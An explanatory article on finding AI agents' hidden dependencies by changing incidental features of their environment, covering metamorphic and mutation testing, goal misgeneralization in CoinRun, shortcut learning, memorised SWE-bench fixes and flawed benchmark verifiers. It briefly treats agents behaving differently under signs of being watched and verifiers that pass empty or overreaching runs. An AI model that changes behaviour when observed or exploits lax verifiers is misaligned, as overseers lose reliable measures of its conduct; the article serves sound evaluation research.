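# Changing an AI agent's environment on purpose to find out what it relies on

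## Hidden dependencies and the two testing ideas used to find them

An AI agent can succeed at a task for reasons its developers never intended. It may depend on a familiar file name, or on a button being in its usual corner of the page. One way to check is to change such a feature while keeping the task the same, then run the agent again and compare the results. This method draws on two older ideas from software testing, metamorphic testing and mutation testing.

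In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system tries different actions and adjusts towards those that bring reward. They put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall, and the network learned to reach it reliably. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles competently to reach the right-hand end, but it mostly ignored the coin.

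That result could mean the network had learned either to run right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the researchers built levels where the character could pass through the end wall. The character reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests the network had learned to run right.

A raw success rate would have been misleading, because a character that runs right bumps into some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

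### Agents, environments and incidental features

The CoinRun player was a network that saw only pixels. Most current work concerns agents that combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that runs the loop of prompts, tool calls and results and lets the model act through tools over many steps. An agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold. *SWE-rebench* (2025) lists elaborate prompts, retries and validation loops among the things that heavily influence scores on SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks from real projects.

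The environment is everything the agent reads or acts on: instructions, tools, files, pages, messages and other people or programs. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a SWE-bench task includes a GitHub issue (typically a bug report), a snapshot of the project's code and an installation in which the code runs. Each task also needs a verifier, a program or judge that decides whether a run succeeded. For SWE-bench, the verifier is a set of scripts that run the project's tests on the agent's patch.

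An incidental feature is a feature of the environment that can change without affecting what counts as doing the task correctly. For example, the name of the file that contains a bug is usually incidental. A hidden dependency is a change in the agent's behaviour that an incidental feature causes, but that can't be seen while the feature stays fixed. The cue is the incidental feature that the behaviour depends on. In CoinRun, the task was to get the coin wherever it was, so the coin's position was incidental, and the cue was its position at the right-hand end.

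### Why a high score cannot reveal a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. An image classifier that recognises cows very well may miss a cow on a beach because it has learned to detect grass. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

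In a toy example, the researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also work on new images with the same arrangement, so the score on those images doesn't show which rule the network learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

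Adding test cases doesn't help if the cue still goes along with the right answer in all of them, because two rules that give the same answer in every case get the same score. The 2023 replication of CoinRun trained its agent on 100,000 levels, but their variety didn't help because the coin was on the right in every one. Varying the coin's position did help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

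Psychologists know the problem from animals. Rats once seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although their eyes are poorly equipped for it, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. (Geirhos and colleagues have the story from a personal communication, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.)

A benchmark for language-model agents may contain hundreds of tasks, but each task usually comes with only one set of file names, one wording and one layout. These details can affect scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points when the code kept its meaning but no longer looked familiar. An agent could therefore get a high score on the fixed version with or without relying on a shortcut.

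### Metamorphic relations

When testers change an agent's environment, it can be hard to know what the agent should do in the changed version. Software testers call a mechanism that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, that this problem is severe for language-model agents because a plan or a conversation can be right in many different ways.

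In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed checking whether two outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether a single output is right. The check uses a metamorphic relation, which is a rule stating how behaviour should compare between an original case and a case derived from it.

Few people could say what the first hundred digits of sin 1.234 are, but a tester can find faults in a program that computes them without knowing the true value. Since sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the tester runs the program on 1.234 and again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.90759. A correct program returns 0.943818… both times. If the program returns 0.943818… and then 0.951200…, at least one answer is wrong. The test also catches a program that computes the cosine by mistake, which returns 0.330465… and then −0.330465…. It misses a program that doubles the sine, which returns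 1.887636… both times, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

One example in the 1998 report was a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network, but if the links run both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. Chen and colleagues showed a version with one faulty line, which overwrote a stored distance even when the new route was longer. Comparing the distances in both directions could expose the fault. A metamorphic relation like this one is a claim about the task, and the tester can get it wrong. In a network with one-way links, the two distances can differ, so a tester who used the relation would report faults in correct programs.

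The three also started from tests that the program had already passed, which testers normally put aside. This suits agents because an agent can complete a run successfully while relying on a hidden dependency.

Zheng and colleagues give the general form. Let f be the system under test and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs, some of them original ("source" inputs) and the rest derived from those ("follow-up" inputs). A metamorphic relation is a condition

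R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

that must hold if f is correct. In the sine example x₂ = π − x₁, and R requires f(x₂) = f(x₁). For an agent, x₁ can be a task in its original environment and x₂ the same task in a changed one, with f(x) standing for whatever behaviour the tester cares about, such as the verifier's verdict or the files the agent edited. An agent may behave differently on two runs of the very same input, however. The tester therefore needs baseline runs, which are repeated runs in the unchanged environment, and compares the runs on the changed version against those.

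Suppose a shopping agent has to buy the cheaper of two printers. If the tester swaps the order in which the shop lists them, the agent should still buy the same printer. This is an invariance relation, which requires the relevant behaviour to stay the same. If the tester instead cuts the more expensive printer's price below the other's, the agent should switch. This is a directional relation, which requires the behaviour to change in a stated way. An agent that always buys the first printer listed will pass the original test if the cheaper one is listed first, but it will violate both relations.

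### Mutation testing

Test suites have weaknesses too, and mutation testing measures them. The tester makes a mutant by planting a small fault in a program, then runs the tests on the mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite kills the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The field began in the late 1970s, notably with a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward.

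Offutt, in *A Practical System for Mutation Testing*, uses a tiny function that returns the smaller of two numbers, I and J:

```
Min = I
if J < I then Min = J
return Min
```

He makes three mutants of it. Mutant A changes the first line to Min = J. Mutant B changes the condition in the second line to J > I. Mutant C changes that condition to J < Min. Three possible tests give these results:

| Test | Original | Mutant A | Mutant B | Mutant C |
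|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 4, J = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I = 5, J = 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| I = 3, J = 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A suite that contains only the first test passes on the original program and kills no mutants. The second test kills B, and the third kills both A and B. No test can kill C, because Min already equals I when the program reaches the second line, so comparing J with Min is the same as comparing J with I. C is an equivalent mutant, one that always gives the same output as the original.

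The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

With the second test alone, the score is 1 ÷ (3 − 1), or 50%. Adding the third test brings it to 100%. If the tester forgot to exclude C from the count, even a perfect suite would score only two thirds. Identifying the equivalent mutants can take a lot of work because, as Jia and Harman note, no automatic method can detect all of them. There are also many mutants to check. Offutt counts 44 for this three-line function under the full set of changes that one testing system applied.

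Mutant A also shows that a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. On I = 5, J = 3, the mutant's first line stores 3 where the original stores 5, but the second line then stores 3 in both versions, which removes the difference. To expose a fault, a test has to run the faulty line, that line has to put the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state has to change the output.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gives two hypotheses for why tests that catch such trivial faults should also catch serious ones. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults tend to catch complicated ones too. Jia and Harman report some support for the second, from experiments in which tests that detected the single-change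 mutants also detected over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. Those experiments used conventional programs, so the result may not carry over to agents, which are much messier.

### Variants change the environment, mutants change the agent system

The two ideas are easy to confuse because both involve a small deliberate change and a comparison. A variant is an environment changed only in incidental features, and it tests the agent. A mutant, in work on agents, is an agent system with a fault planted in it, and it tests the test suite. Unchanged behavior on a variant counts in the agent's favor, whereas unchanged test results on a mutant count against the test suite, unless the mutant is equivalent.

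*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) uses an airline's customer-service system in which one agent answers common questions and another changes seats. Rewording the customer's message would produce a variant, while removing the rule that forbids the question-answering agent from changing seats produces a mutant. The mutant would still give the right final answer to most requests, so test suites that check only that answer could easily miss the change. In the paper's experiments, such suites caught only about half of permission violations.

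Published papers often use "mutation" for both ideas. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) adapts mutation testing by varying the directory layout, the wording of the prompt and how explicitly the prompt states what the agent may do. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) has eleven "mutation operators" that rewrite the servers that give agents their tools. The "benchmark mutation" in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) turns formal bug reports into requests like those a developer would type into a chat window. All three change the environment to test agents, but not all of their changes are incidental, since a prompt that is vaguer about permissions arguably sets a different task.

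A few edits could serve either purpose. Kahani and Bagherzadeh make a tool return an error and treat the result as a mutant, to find out whether the tests would catch a broken tool. The same edit could show whether the agent recovers from a broken tool. When a paper on agents mentions "mutation", it is worth checking whether the final score measures the agent or the test suite.

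## Choosing what to change and stating what should stay the same

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes, "I'd like to return the kettle from order 4471 and get my money back." The agent can look up the order, read the shop's returns policy and call a tool named `process_return`. The kettle cost $40 and arrived 27 days ago, and the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A correct run ends with one new return in the shop's database, a $40 refund issued to the customer's card, and no other changes.

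An agent could pass this test for poor reasons, such as approving any message that contains the words "money back" or calling whichever tool comes first in its list. To find out, a tester needs to list the features to change and state, for each one, how the agent's behaviour should change, if at all.

### Listing features by where they enter

Following the information as it reaches the agent can help identify what to change. The customer's request is worded in a certain way, and the scaffold presents the tools under certain names and in a certain order. The tools return files and data in some layout, and the policy page has a design. Everything also happens at a particular time and speed. There may also be signs of who is watching, such as a notice that staff will review the conversation or a customer address that looks made up for a test.

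*ToolRobustBench* (2026) similarly groups its changes by whether they affect the tool interface, the user's request, the tools' output or the running system. Each of these areas can have several features to change. For tool names alone, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tries synonyms, small insertions such as an extra "the", and anonymous identifiers that leave the agent with only the tools' descriptions.

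For each feature, the tester can ask whether changing it would make a competent person doing the same job act differently. A shop clerk would issue the same refund whether the customer wrote "refund" or "money back", so the wording is incidental. Some changes in published test suites would alter what a competent person does. *ToolRobustBench*, for example, includes requests that leave out details or contradict themselves, and a good clerk would respond to those with a question. These requests test something useful, but they give the agent a different task.

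The comparison depends on how the person would act, not on what they would notice. A clerk might notice a sign about staff reviews and work a little more carefully, but the shop would still owe the customer $40. The clerk also needs the same information as the agent. If the tester replaces the tool names with anonymous identifiers and the descriptions are vague, the clerk would be stuck too, because the change has removed information the task requires.

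### Why a suite needs both kinds of relation

Once the tester has a list of features, they need a metamorphic relation for each change, which states how the output should or should not respond. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues included invariance and directional tests in CheckList, a general method for testing language models. They tried it on commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating, but Google's service failed 20.8% of these invariance tests. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." should not make the rating more positive, but it failed 34.6% of these directional tests.

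The refund agent's six features each get an invariance relation and a directional one:

| Feature | The agent should issue the same refund if... | The agent should act differently if... |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | the customer writes "Please refund the kettle from order 4471" | the customer asks to return the toaster from that order (refund the toaster instead) |
| Tool names and order | `process_return` moves from first to last in the list | `process_return` now gives only store credit and a new tool refunds cards (use the new tool) |
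| Data layout | the order record lists the kettle second instead of first | the record shows that the kettle arrived 45 days ago (no refund) |
| Page design | the 30-day rule moves from the top of the policy page to a table at the bottom | the page gives a limit of 14 days (no refund) |
| Timing | the order lookup takes four seconds instead of one | the customer cancels the request before the agent issues the refund (no refund) |
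| Signs of who is watching | a notice says that staff will review the conversation | a supervisor tells the agent to hold refunds on this order (no refund) |

In the last row, the directional change has to include an instruction, since being watched gives the agent no good reason to decide differently.

An agent that ignores everything and always refunds $40 for a kettle would satisfy every relation in the middle column. Something similar happened with a robot. *HumanoidToolBench* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.7, a model that controls a humanoid robot using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the robot had to pick up a tool and break two blocks of ice. It succeeded in 77 of 100 runs with the original instruction, 70 of 100 with a paraphrase, and 84 of 100 with the instruction "The weather is nice today".

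The robot barely needed its instructions, because each scene in its training data came with only one task. A tester who tried only the paraphrase would have seen a modest drop and might have concluded that the robot followed instructions fairly well. Jang and colleagues tested a single scene, and they note that a proper test of instruction following would need instructions that conflict with the scene, which would make it a directional test.

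*STAGE* (2026), another set of tests for robots, combines the two kinds. It keeps the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changes only the instruction. Some changes should redirect the robot to another object or another first step, while blank or impossible instructions should stop it from acting. Paraphrases serve as a control for how much the robot's movements vary with wording alone. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) does the same for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The answer should stay the same if a change leaves the relevant evidence intact, but should follow the new documents if the change inserts a contradictory fact.

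Directional tests used alone also miss some shortcuts. A refund agent that reads only the first line of the policy page would correctly refuse to refund the kettle when that line sets a 14-day limit. The tester would discover this shortcut only by moving the rule further down the page.

### What to compare

"The same refund" could mean the same entry in the database, the same steps or the same message to the customer. The final state of the environment is usually the clearest thing to compare. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and shop customers, scores runs this way. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the benchmark's scorer computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the final database. Corrupting one database entry in a successful run turned the pass into a fail.

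However, the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. If the refund agent reads three other customers' orders along the way, the database looks the same. A justified refusal and doing nothing also leave the same final state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent using GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of these tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. The problem is smaller in the shop tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that an empty run passed 5 of 115.

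Four of the directional changes in the refund table should end without a refund, so an agent that crashed at the start would reach the right final state in all four. The tester would catch the crash by comparing those runs with the original case, where the refund is due.

A check on the final state can also be too strict. The refund agent might record the reason for the return as "unwanted" in one run and "changed mind" in another, and an exact comparison of the databases would flag a difference that doesn't matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that checkers accept every solution the task statement allows, and that their designers test them on valid alternatives.

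Comparing actions can reveal changes that don't show up in the final result. In some tasks in *HumanoidToolBench*, Jang and colleagues added a decoy, such as a stick too short to reach the ball. The share of runs in which GR00T N1.7 first touched the correct tool fell from 87.3% to 77.2%, but its success rate went from 36.0% to 39.0%. However, more than one sequence of actions can be correct. The refund agent may read the policy before or after the order, so a relation that required the same sequence of tool calls would raise false alarms. It's safer to compare only the actions that matter, such as whether the agent checked the delivery date before it issued the refund.

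Another option is effort, measured in steps, time or the amount of text the model produces. Zheng and colleagues describe a test for wasteful plans by agents in a simulator. If an incidental change leads the agent to a plan that takes less effort, its original plan must have taken more than necessary. But effort is a poor measure of whether the agent did the job properly, since a refund agent that stopped checking delivery dates would look more efficient.

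The customer sees the text of the answer, but the agent can write that a refund is on its way without having issued one. Texts are also hard to compare automatically, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ in one digit and mean different things.

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, relied on text. They gave seven models 19 reasoning problems from eight fields, including physics, economics and statistics. Although they describe the models as agents, the models had no tools and simply wrote out solutions. Each problem came in eight versions, which the researchers call metamorphic relations:

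- Identity leaves the problem unchanged, as a baseline.
- Paraphrase rewords it.
- Reordering changes the order of independent facts.
- Expansion adds explanations that the solver doesn't need.
- Contraction removes unnecessary words.
- Academic context presents it as, for example, an exam question.
- Business context presents it as a problem at work.
- Contrast adds an alternative scenario or a common misconception. The researchers included this one as a control, since it doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

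They scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution. A program converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. They called a response stable if the change moved this score by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of its responses stable. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average score, but only 50.7% of its responses were stable. The contrast version lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449.

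De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile, but their figures are mixed. Three of the model families came in two sizes, and in two of those families the larger model was stable more often (67.1% against 50.7% for Hermes, and 64.5% against 27.0% for gpt-oss). Each model answered each version only once, with some randomness in its sampling, so part of the instability may be chance. A similarity score also doesn't measure correctness. A correct answer could lose points for discussing the alternative scenario at length, and a solution with one wrong number could score well.

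### Action metamorphic relations

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives a formal definition of relations that compare final states. A task is a tuple

τ = (d, S₀, T, v)

where d is the task description in ordinary language, S₀ is the initial state of the environment, T is the set of tools and v is the verifier. The agent makes a series of tool calls that turn S₀ into a final state S_f. The verifier looks at both states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, so a run succeeds if v(S_f, S₀) = 1.

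An action metamorphic relation is a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ turns one task description into another, and ψ states how the final state should change as a result. In most cases ψ is the identity, which means that nothing should change, and the relation becomes

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

where S′_f is the final state after the agent has worked from the changed description. The agent is free to call different tools or write a different message, provided that the verdict stays the same.

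For the refund agent, φ could reword the customer's message, with ψ as the identity. In the toaster test, φ replaces "kettle" with "toaster", and ψ maps the state where the shop has refunded the kettle to one where it has refunded the toaster. Gupta's φ changes only the description, so a tester who wants to reorder the tools or redesign the policy page has to extend φ to T or S₀. The equation also holds if the agent fails both times, so it is most useful on tasks the agent usually passes in its baseline runs.

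A verifier that checks too little can miss violations of the relation. In one of Gupta's tasks, the agent has to book a passenger, Bob, on the cheapest flight from London to Paris, where one flight costs 300 and the other 500. The verifier checks only that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, so an agent that booked him on both would pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend that verifiers also check parts of the state that the task should not change.

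Gupta tested two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in both ReAct, a scaffold that alternates between reasoning and actions, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.75%.

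Each of these percentages covers only 160 runs, with two trials for each combination of task, scaffold and condition, so Gemini's drop amounts to 14 more failures (from 5 to 19). Half of the runs at each level of rewording also included deliberate tool failures. The heaviest level combined paraphrases with irrelevant information and corrections in the middle of the task, so we can't tell which of them caused the additional failures. The result is reasonable evidence that these agents were sensitive to how users made their requests, but we can't tell from it what the agents were relying on, and it may not hold for newer models.

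### Faults test recovery

*ReliabilityBench* deliberately introduced faults, in which part of the environment stops working as it should, such as timeouts, rate limits (a service temporarily refusing further calls), incomplete responses and out-of-date data. A clerk whose payment system timed out would also act differently, perhaps by waiting and trying again. Tests with faults therefore measure how well the agent recovers, and a change in its behaviour after a fault is not a sign of a hidden dependency.

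Recovery matters for the refund agent too. If `process_return` times out after the database has recorded the return, an agent that just calls the tool again may refund $80. The agent should check the order first. Gupta found that the ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. In a separate experiment with one type of fault at a time, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits. The difference is four runs out of 80, so it may well be chance.

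Some changes can be either incidental or faults, depending on the details. A slow reply is incidental if it arrives within the time limit, whereas a missing reply is a fault. Gupta counts changes in data format as faults, but renaming a field from "delivered" to "delivery date" is incidental if the tool's documentation changes with it, and a fault only if the documentation still gives the old name. It's best to test the two kinds of change separately, because otherwise a falling score could mean either that the agent depends on a certain wording or that it gives up too easily when a tool fails.

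### Relations that look valid but are not

Another invariance test is to run the refund agent's conversation a week later, since a clerk would treat next Tuesday's customers the same as this Tuesday's. For the test to be valid, the tester has to move every date in the environment forward by a week, including the order and delivery dates. Otherwise, the time since the kettle arrived grows from 27 days to 34, which is past the shop's limit. A correct agent would then refuse the refund, and the tester would report a fault that doesn't exist. One of Gupta's relations has a similar problem, because it replaces a date with "tomorrow", which is valid only if the agent's clock shows the day before that date.

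Such mistakes are common in tests of language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated their relations explicitly, and catalogued 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Under most of these relations, the output should stay equivalent. They then built LLMORPH, a tool that tests language models against 36 of them.

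*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a test in which a short passage says glaciers form in areas called cirques, and a question asks which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the passage doesn't say. After the tool inserted some extra spaces, the model answered "cirque".

The main experiments ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 across four tasks. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked 967 of the reported violations by hand (elsewhere they give the number as 937) and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% false alarms. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share of real faults among all reported violations could be higher or lower. The false alarm rate ranged from 0%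 to 70% across relations and tasks.

Most false alarms came from changing the input too much or too little. For example, one relation misspells a word, and the program that applied it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and both are right.

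Whether a relation is valid can depend on which form of output the tester compares. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) treats replacing "good" with "great" in a film review as a change that preserves the meaning. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise the sentiment score. Such a replacement should not change a label of "positive" or "negative", but a small rise in a score on a scale could be correct.

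Satisfying a relation doesn't prove that the model's answer is right either. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the second answer was wrong as well. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Some of those failures were false alarms, but the rest were faults that checking only the original answer would have missed.

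Repeating the runs does not remove false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine times. Among the real faults in their sample, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. If the change has altered the right answer, a correct model will "fail" every time. The refund agent would refuse to refund the kettle on day 34 in every run, and the tester might take that consistency as strong evidence of a fault.

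The tester therefore has to check the relation itself. *When Knowledge Changes* uses a language model to judge whether each change kept the evidence needed for the answer, and relies on that judgment rather than on the change's intended effect. Changes to program code allow stricter checks of equivalence, although Zheng and colleagues report that many shared code transformations accidentally alter what the program does. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists new relations for agents among the open research problems and advises developers to start with five to ten relations specific to their system. Someone who knows the shop's rules could check that many by hand for the refund agent.

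## Building variants that still pose the same task

Suppose a tester renames the files in a software project, and a coding agent's success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The agent may have relied on its memory of the old names. But the renaming may instead have broken something, removed a clue that any programmer would have used, or made the code harder to read. In those cases the old names were part of the task, so the drop is not evidence of a hidden dependency.

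A variant should pose the same task as the original, give the agent the same information, and be no harder for someone who has never seen either version. Difficulty is the hardest of these to check. In *RepoMirage* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues raised difficulty on purpose. They started from SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had checked. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed decoys near the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs worked as before, but the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files agents opened per issue rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

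Li and colleagues needed the extra difficulty because they wanted to know how well agents piece together scattered information. The same difficulty would be a flaw in a test for hidden dependencies, and running the project's tests would not reveal it.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes SchrodingerRepo, a system meant to change how a project looks without making the task harder. SWE-bench takes its issues from popular open-source projects, so models have probably seen much of the code, and some of the fixes, in training.

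The researchers first checked whether models remembered the issues. They gave each model an issue's ID and a few fragments of its description, with no access to the code, and then revealed the rest piece by piece. Every model produced details that weren't in the prompt, such as which file to change, for more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. A model can remember a fix without needing that memory to succeed, so the researchers then disguised the projects at four levels to find out whether agents depended on familiar features.

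At Level 1, one language model rewrites the issue by rephrasing and reordering the text and dropping inessential details. Another checks the result against the original, and the system restores any missing requirements. A human engineer then reviews the new text.

Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and variables. A program collects their names, ignoring names that belong to Python or outside libraries, then splits each name into words and gives each word a substitute. For example, in Django, a framework for building websites, the `QuerySet` class represents a database query and its results. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", the class becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" can replace "Query" in other names too.

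The files on disk keep their real names. A translator between the agent and the project replaces the names in everything the agent reads and reverses the replacement in the commands the agent sends. If the agent asks for `ledger.py`, the computer might open `query.py`. The translator records the substitutions it has made during the run and reverses only those.

Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file, but not every order works. A file might define a class `Document`, a class `Invoice` that builds on `Document`, and a function `add_tax`. Python reads the file from top to bottom, so `Document` has to come before `Invoice`, but `add_tax` can go anywhere. That leaves three valid orders out of six. The system draws a graph with an arrow between any two definitions where one depends on the other, then randomly picks an order that respects every arrow (a randomised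 topological sort). A name that appears only inside a function's body adds no arrow, because Python doesn't look it up until the function runs.

At level 4, a language-model agent rewrites the code near the bug, with instructions to preserve what the code does, including the bug. To save computing time, the researchers rewrote only the code that the official fix changes and applied the reordering only to the files containing that code. This carries a small risk, because rewritten code that looks out of place could reveal where the bug is.

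### Checking the variants

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 published code transformations that were supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged; 23 of them changed it.

SchrodingerRepo uses the project's own tests to catch such mistakes in reordered and rewritten code. SWE-bench has two sets of tests for each issue. One set covers features that already work, and the other fails until someone fixes the bug. The system keeps a variant V only if

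Pass_to_Pass(V) = 1 and Fail_to_Pass(V) = 0

The first condition means the working features still work. The second means the bug is still there, since a rewrite could fix it by accident and leave the agent with nothing to do. These tests can't detect changes in behaviour they don't cover.

Renaming leaves the real code unchanged, so the risk is a bad translation, which needs a different check. The translator therefore leaves the command unchanged and translates only the file names, symbols or code that the agent passes to it.

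Human reviewers also inspected 100 random samples from each level and confirmed that both versions described the same task and bug and gave equivalent information. If all 100 samples at a level were sound, the true share of flawed variants is probably below about 3%. But the reviewers saw both versions, and it's easier to see that two texts agree than to notice what a newcomer would miss. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used a stricter check when it repaired the instructions of a coding benchmark. A second engineer had to solve each revised task from its text alone.

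The verifier can also stop working properly when names change. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ALIAS* using TLA+, a language for describing how a computer system should behave. They asked models to write 111 TLA+ specifications from English descriptions, then replaced the names in the tasks with random strings. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, which looks like strong evidence of memorisation.

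Most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the verifier checked for at least one name missing from the description. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK` in the original version, but after the renaming it would have had to guess a name like `Octvcq`. The researchers built another verifier that compared what the specifications did and ignored their names. On the 90 tasks it could handle, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1. SchrodingerRepo avoids the most obvious form of this problem by translating the agent's changes back into the original names before the tests run.

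None of these checks measures difficulty, and a rewrite can make a task easier as well as harder. In an example from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), a rewrite moved a complicated condition into a variable. A repair model that had struggled with the original could then fix the bug just by negating the result. A variant that makes the task easier in this way could hide a real dependency.

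### Results by model and level

The researchers ran four models in mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold that lets a model work through a command line. They made three variants of each issue from different random seeds and averaged the results. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
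| Issue text rewritten | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | – |
| Names replaced | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | – |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | – |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | – |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |

Gemini's success rate dropped the most with all four changes, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its figure isn't comparable with the others. In the three models where they tested each change separately, renaming lowered success the most. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered success as much as all four changes together.

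The average number of actions also rose, from 20 to 33 for GPT-5.1, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. The researchers classified the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek and found that over 80% were exploration of the project rather than editing or testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched files, while DeepSeek also ran many small experiments on the code. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's heavier exploration helped it recover what it had lost, which is plausible, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it.

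One Django issue shows how large the extra effort could be. Django generates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for certain fields, where FOO is the field's name, and a bug made it overwrite a user's own method of the same name. In the original project, the agent searched `django/db/models/` for similar names and immediately found the right file. In the variant, that folder was called `storage_engine/object_models/`, and the generated methods had names like `render_FOO_label`. There the agent listed folders, searched the source code and tests, read the surrounding code and set up a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same fix, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

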